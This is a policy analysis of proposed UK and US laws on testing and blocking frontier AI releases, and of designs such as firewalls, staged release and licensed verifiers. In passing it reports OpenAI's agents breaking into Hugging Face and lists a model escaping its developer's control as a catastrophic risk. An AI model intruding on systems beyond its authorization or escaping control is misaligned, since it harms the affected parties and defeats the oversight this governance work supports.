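### Britain's unfulfilled promise

The British government said in the July 2024 King's Speech that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give UK AISI more independence from ministers. Parliament has not passed such a law, and the institute still tests models under voluntary agreements.

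Legal powers would help if a developer preferred not to submit a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. They would have been less useful in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the institute. Britain could have made testing a condition of selling a model there, but companies would then have had to choose between offending the White House and giving up British customers.

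### American proposals before November 2026

The American proposals differ most in what would have to happen before a launch.

| Proposal | Who tests | Before release | Who could block it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer must be taking part in testing | Nobody, on test results alone | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
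| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | CAISI tests the model, unless it misses its deadline | Nobody | A company's proposal |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors, once a year | The developer publishes a report | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | In House committees since July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Evaluations are periodic, not tied to each launch | The government, if grave harm is imminent | Anthropic is revising it |
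| Revised FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The federal government | Sponsor released a summary on November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | The developer must obtain approval | The federal government | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | The model must meet federal standards | The commerce secretary | Discussion draft |

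Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce even the newest ones again.

The earliest of these bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, written by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). News reports differ on whether a model would have to pass the tests before it could be deployed. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a system meets the bill's safety criteria. Biometric Update describes a ban that applies only if the developer isn't complying with the program.

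The bill would make testing mandatory without giving the government a clear veto over releases, since the deployment ban depends on whether the developer takes part and hands over the material that officials request. It could still lead to a veto, because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, that plan would recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements.

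The penalty is at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update says would deter even the largest companies. But the minimum fine may not deter the company in the earlier example, which stood to earn $20 million a day from a launch, because it would be only 5% of that revenue.

Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board that would get access to models 45 days before release. By the earlier estimate, that is long enough for testers to design a new test or check one repair. Opponents blocked the bill on September 29, 2026, the day President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed their voluntary accord. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

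### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June 2026, soon after Executive Order 14409 made federal testing voluntary. The framework would make CAISI's tests mandatory but would not let CAISI block a release. In 2023, OpenAI had called for licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The framework contains other duties that could reveal bad results. OpenAI proposes requiring large developers to publish how they evaluate severe risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. But each company would write its own report and could redact proprietary information, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks could cover almost anything. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its report was complete. The institute suggests that developers also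 file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could then see what the public version left out. This modest change would make it much riskier to omit something like the water-plant result.

OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The institute warns that this could leave a gap if Congress overrode state laws years before CAISI had working tests. California's law is already in force, so developers would have fewer legal obligations during that time than they do now.

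### The first FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, licensed private verifiers would have monitored the most powerful models and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, and a judge would have decided after hearing from the company.

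The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It moved the decision from the courts to the commerce secretary but limited it to emergencies. The bill would work in stages:

1. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, for which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a 72-hour limit.
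2. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
3. The Commerce Department licenses the private auditors and sets rules on their conflicts of interest. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, adds that GAO, Congress's audit office, would check whether there were enough of them.
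4. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that this includes models in use only inside the company.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the same threshold for catastrophic harm as California's law. A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million. That is half a day's revenue in the earlier example, so the bill's criminal penalties would probably deter the developer more.

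An annual audit might also miss the water-plant attack. If the auditors last visited ten months ago and the model launches in six weeks, they won't see it until after its release. Even if the secretary heard about the attack, a 2% success rate in a simulation might not count as an imminent danger when nobody was known to be planning an attack.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws would have applied immediately, but its audits would have started later. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), officials would have had 180 days to write rules, and auditors would then have needed licenses before starting work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a market of private auditors would take years to build. It also objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. The bill's emergency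 power partly answers that objection, but officials could use it only when catastrophe was imminent.

Members of Congress were working on other blocking powers at the same time. A House bill unveiled in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

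### Anthropic's high threshold

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

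Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The most serious findings should therefore reach officials who could block the model, but that duty would not cover lesser flaws. This might make engineers more willing to discuss unproven suspicions, though it would also keep officials from hearing about some real dangers.

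Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim depends on whether officials would keep the export-control powers they used against Fable 5, which did not require them to prove any particular level of harm. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill reflected the company's published framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

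### Three proposals with a power to block

By early December, three stronger proposals were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a marked change from July 2025, when the Senate was considering a ten-year pause on state AI regulation. It voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

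Under the revised **FRONTIER Act**, private verifiers would evaluate models under a new regulator's supervision, and the government could block a dangerous one. The bill would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have trouble knowing in advance what result would get a model blocked. Companies made much the same complaint about the Fable 5 shutdown. Trahan released a summary of the new version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill.

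Senator Adam Schiff introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3. It is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need to have an independent verification organization evaluate its model, and then get the government's approval before releasing it. Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent to launch Fable 5, so Hashim and colleagues overstate the present system when they say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

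Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on November 19 and then a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed others through actions the developers did not intend.

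Evaluators who worked beside the developer's staff would be more likely to hear about the water-plant attack than an auditor who visited once a year. But they would be government employees whose findings could stop the launch, so engineers might be more careful about what they told them. METR's researchers at Anthropic have a similar position inside the company, but without government power to stop a launch. Private verifiers under the other two bills would be less directly connected to the official who decides, though it is unclear whether that would keep engineers candid.

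SAFE also covers more than release. CAISI could make a company set limits on how quickly its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which a rule that applies only from launch could not do.

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described a narrower power, a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft appears to contain both that power and a broader one to enforce standards, which would start later. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later.

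If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the standards and testing would begin in January 2029. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer could launch six more models before then. Officials could stop any of them in an emergency, but they would have no evaluators inside the companies to tell them when to do so. The next president would take office the same month the standards and testing began.

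## Can candid testing and a binding release decision exist together?

An authority can't promise developers that bad findings will never delay a launch and also promise the public that it will stop dangerous models. But it can limit who learns of the findings, how much they harm the developer, or which dangers justify stopping a release. Seven designs are meant to preserve both candor and a binding decision, and a legislature could combine several of them.

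### A firewall between testers and the deciding body

Under a firewall, a testing team works closely with the developer's engineers but does not share what it learns with the body that approves releases. That body relies on the developer's formal application and its own tests. Engineers can therefore share a hunch or an unfinished result with the testing team without putting it on the official record. This protects informal candor, which a statute can hardly compel, but the approving body knows less than it could.

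American workplace safety already has a firewall of this kind. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers, but employers can also ask a state consultant, who can't fine them, to look for hazards. OSHA's federal rule *Relationship to enforcement* requires the consultants to have their own managers and, with a few exceptions, bars them from giving OSHA an employer's name or file for use in enforcement.

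The employer must still fix serious hazards. OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual Chapter 7* (2006), guidance that expired at the end of 2007, told consultants to set the shortest deadline an employer could reasonably meet. To get an extension, the employer had to show that it had tried in good faith to meet the deadline, that the cause of the delay was beyond its control, and that it was protecting workers in the meantime. AI testers could likewise give a developer more time to fix a problem if the developer switched off the affected feature. But OSHA doesn't approve workplaces before they open, so an employer who calls a consultant doesn't risk having its opening blocked.

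The hardest case for a firewall is when the testers learn of a grave danger and the deciding body doesn't. Suppose the engineers tell the testing team about the water-plant attack. The deciding body tries the same attack 20 times, which gives it about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing, and approves the model. One part of the government has then certified a model as safe when another part knows it is dangerous. No government could defend that after a real attack, so the firewall needs exceptions.

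OSHA's rule suggests three exceptions to confidentiality. Consultants may give OSHA an employer's file if the employer fails to remove an imminent danger or to correct a serious hazard. OSHA may also obtain the consultant's report if it later has independent reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected, created it again or lied. AI would need a fourth exception for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because nobody could correct a mistake afterward. For those models, testers should report any serious flaw that remains when the developer asks for approval.

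With these exceptions, the most a tester can honestly promise is to keep a flaw confidential if the developer fixes it in time. That promise provides nearly complete confidentiality for a jailbreak that engineers can patch in a week, but almost none for a general ability to break into networks, which has no patch. If one flaw in 20 crossed the firewall and caused a delay that cost $50 million, telling the testers about a flaw would cost the developer an average of only $2.5 million more. But a developer can usually guess which flaws will cross, so the firewall does the least to encourage candor about the most dangerous ones.

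The testers could soften this by passing on only the technical finding, without the engineer's name or the conversation behind it. They could also ask the deciding body to run a particular test without explaining why, but the request itself would be a strong hint.

A firewall could also fail if the same officials supervised both sides. The plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House would make an American firewall less credible, so a statute would have to give the testers separate managers and a separate budget.

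### Protection for flaws reported early

A law could instead let the deciding body hear everything but protect developers that report flaws quickly. A developer that reported a serious flaw within 72 hours of finding it would owe no fine for the carelessness that caused it, while one that hid the flaw would owe far more than it had saved by avoiding a delay. The Environmental Protection Agency's 21-day limit would be too long, since a developer that found a flaw three weeks before launch could release the model before its report was due.

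This design encourages developers to share their worst results, but it punishes carelessness less. Its main weakness is that developers fear delay more than fines. Forgiving a $10 million fine does little for a company that expects its report to cause a 30-day hold costing $600 million. The authority would also have to promise to decide quickly, for example within five working days, whether a reported flaw should affect the launch.

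Developers could abuse the protection by reporting every trivial fault, much as one airline's pilots once filed forms whenever they might have broken a rule. They could also dispute when they found a flaw. The engineers might date the water-plant discovery from the first successful run, or from the day they understood why it had worked. A law could avoid that dispute by dating discovery from the first successful run and requiring the company to log its tests automatically.

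None of this makes a developer look for flaws, unless the penalty also covers serious ones that it never searched for.

### A duty to submit, with an emergency stop

Congress could require developers to submit every frontier model for testing but let officials stop a launch only in an emergency. OpenAI's blueprint would require testing but wouldn't let officials stop a release. The original FRONTIER Act would let them stop one, but it doesn't require developers to submit each model to the government. Under a law that did both, most bad results wouldn't change the launch date, so engineers would have less reason to hide them. Testers would also be sure of early access. The public would give up protection against flaws that are serious but not urgent.

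The FRONTIER Act applies to imminent catastrophic risks, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as "present or impending". The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

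Officials might stretch the word "imminent" to cover any risk that worried them. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan limits this by making the emergency power the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would have barred the export-control order against Fable 5 if officials had cited such a risk, though they could still avoid the rule by citing a different reason.

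The bill is weaker on appeals. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one. It could ask for a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the secretary or someone the secretary chose would decide the outcome. For a model that earned $20 million a day, a 45-day order would cost $900 million before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. A secretary could get a lot of cooperation just by mentioning a possible order. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would reduce that leverage without removing the power to act quickly.

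Officials might also run out of time to test a model. OpenAI proposes letting the developer launch if CAISI misses its deadline, but the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a short extension.

### Staged release

Under staged release, an unfavorable test result restricts who may use a model or what it can do. A model with dangerous cyber abilities might go first to hospitals, utilities and security companies, then to the public once those organizations had repaired their systems.

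A bad test result would then cost a developer less. If a restricted launch brought in 60% of the expected revenue, a 30-day restriction would cost the developer in the earlier example $240 million instead of $600 million. The developer would be more willing to share its worst results, though $240 million is still a large loss. In return, the public accepts that some people will use a model with a known danger. An employee of a trusted partner could misuse the model, or a thief could steal the partner's login.

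Choosing trusted partners gives officials another way to do favors, because Executive Order 14409 lets officials and developers pick the partners without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organization does. A small water utility could then show that it qualified.

Because restrictions are less drastic than refusals, officials might impose them on nearly every model and leave them in place. Each restriction should have an end date and a stated condition for lifting it earlier. For a model with open weights, the restricted stage would have to be a hosted service, like the one Moonshot ran before publishing Kimi K3's weights.

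### Evaluators inside the company

Placing evaluators inside a company throughout development protects more aspects of candor than any other design. The evaluators can hear about a flaw months before launch, when fixing it may cause no delay. They can pick up hunches in conversation. They can also see how often the company ran a test, which makes it hard to submit only the passing results.

Evaluators give up some independence in return. They may come to identify with the people they work beside, and they lose access to the model if the company ends the arrangement. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a single agreement covering several years of company funding and access to models, including internal ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

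Engineers might also stop talking to evaluators who could halt the launch. This design therefore works best with a firewall that lets evaluators pass on only the kinds of findings everyone has agreed on in advance. Moving evaluators to a different company each year would limit friendships but waste some of what they had learned.

The arrangement needs many skilled people. Six evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $10.5 million a year at $350,000 each, slightly more than Congress appropriated for all of CAISI in 2026.

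### Separating the standard from the test

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that officials set the threshold for covered models and that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test models against it. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies authorize cloud services.

This mainly protects the accuracy of the measurement. An official who wanted a particular answer would have to overrule an outside assessor, and a developer could point out a mistake to someone other than the decision-maker. That might make developers somewhat more willing to share ambiguous results. But the extra step would use up part of a 30-day review, and while the threshold stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials followed the assessment.

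Government sponsors, especially the Defense Department, fund the centers, and developers would not pay them. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic might hesitate to show its worst results to an assessor whose main customer is the Pentagon.

### Private verifiers and industry self-regulation

Independent verification organizations would put private experts between the developer and the government. The original FRONTIER Act would require them only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would also require annual audits, including for smaller frontier developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while a verifier judges whether its safety practices are good enough.

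Verifiers would have a right to unredacted records and access to staff, and would have to disclose any material limits on what they could see. They would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no official chance to soften them first. The reports would be exempt from federal public-records requests, though developers would have to publish redacted copies. This protects access to records and the sharing of bad results, but the government gives up much of its ability to examine the model directly.

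The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. Nguyen and colleagues compare such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The bill tries to counter this through licensing. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

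Whether that is enough depends partly on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose it has five equal clients and would lose one by reporting a serious flaw. If it hid the flaw and was found out, it would lose its license and all five clients. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. With two clients, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and with one, reporting would never be the better choice. Few companies meet the bill's spending threshold, so most verifiers would have few clients.

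Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market in verification. Competition could produce better tests, but it would also let a developer choose a lenient verifier. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own verifier directly.

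The main argument for private verifiers is that they don't work for the White House, but under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes their licenses. The secretary would also decide how to respond to an imminent danger, and Sexton points out that this exposes the decision to politics. The bill therefore protects the verifier's judgment better than the government's response to it. Payment is the easier problem, because a common fund and independent selection would solve most of it. Protecting verifiers from political pressure would require clear grounds for revoking a license and a quick appeal to a court. Because there are only about five leading developers, the institute thinks government assessors might be faster to set up and more independent of industry, but that argument is weaker when the government's own testers are losing their independence.

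An industry self-regulatory body would go further by letting companies fund and help govern their own regulator. Hassabis would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit AI companies to set up such a body.

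A shared body could compare flaws across companies and warn all of them about a common weakness. But developers might withhold information if they thought rivals on its board could learn their secrets. The body would also attract spies, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues note that public representatives outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, yet critics worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift its priorities.

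Under this proposal, money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards, companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. The public would see ratings, each developer would get confidential findings about its own models, and cleared officials would see classified details. This would keep a developer's findings from its rivals, but without the power to refuse approval, the body might become little more than a rubber stamp for the industry.

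### One flaw, three weeks before launch

Suppose the engineers discover the water-plant attack 21 days before launch and tell an outside tester that day. Under the firewall, assume release requires approval and testers must tell the deciding body about any serious flaw still unfixed a week before launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, assume a verifier had already approved the company's safeguards and everyone uses the full time the bill allows.

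| Time | Firewall | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days before launch | Testers reproduce the attack and start work on a repair with the engineers | The verifier concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds |
| 14 days before | Testers attack the first repair and suggest changes | The verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department |
| 7 days before | If the flaw remains, testers tell the deciding body | The developer sends the verifier its repair plan |
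| Launch day | The model launches only with approval | The verifier gives its opinion of the plan, and the developer may launch whatever it says |
| 7 days after | Testers check that the repair still works | The developer's response and the verifier's opinion are due at the Commerce Department |

If the repair works, the model can launch safely on time under either design. The testers would need about 150 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 2% (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). They could run that many automated attacks within the three weeks. Under the firewall, though, water utilities might never learn of the weakness unless the testers could send them an anonymous warning.

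If the repair fails, the firewall's exception lets the deciding body hold the model back. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that considered the danger imminent would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to launch without the tools that let the model operate other computers. If either of them didn't consider the danger imminent, the developer could launch with the flaw.

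The engineers might also wait before telling anyone. Under the firewall they have good reason to speak on day 21, while there is still time for a confidential repair. An engineer who doubts that any repair will work has less reason, because the testers will have to report the flaw in two weeks. The verifier, unlike the firewall's testers, can demand the company's records, so it might find the four successful runs even if no one mentions them. Giving the testers the same right to see test logs would make silence riskier for the engineers.
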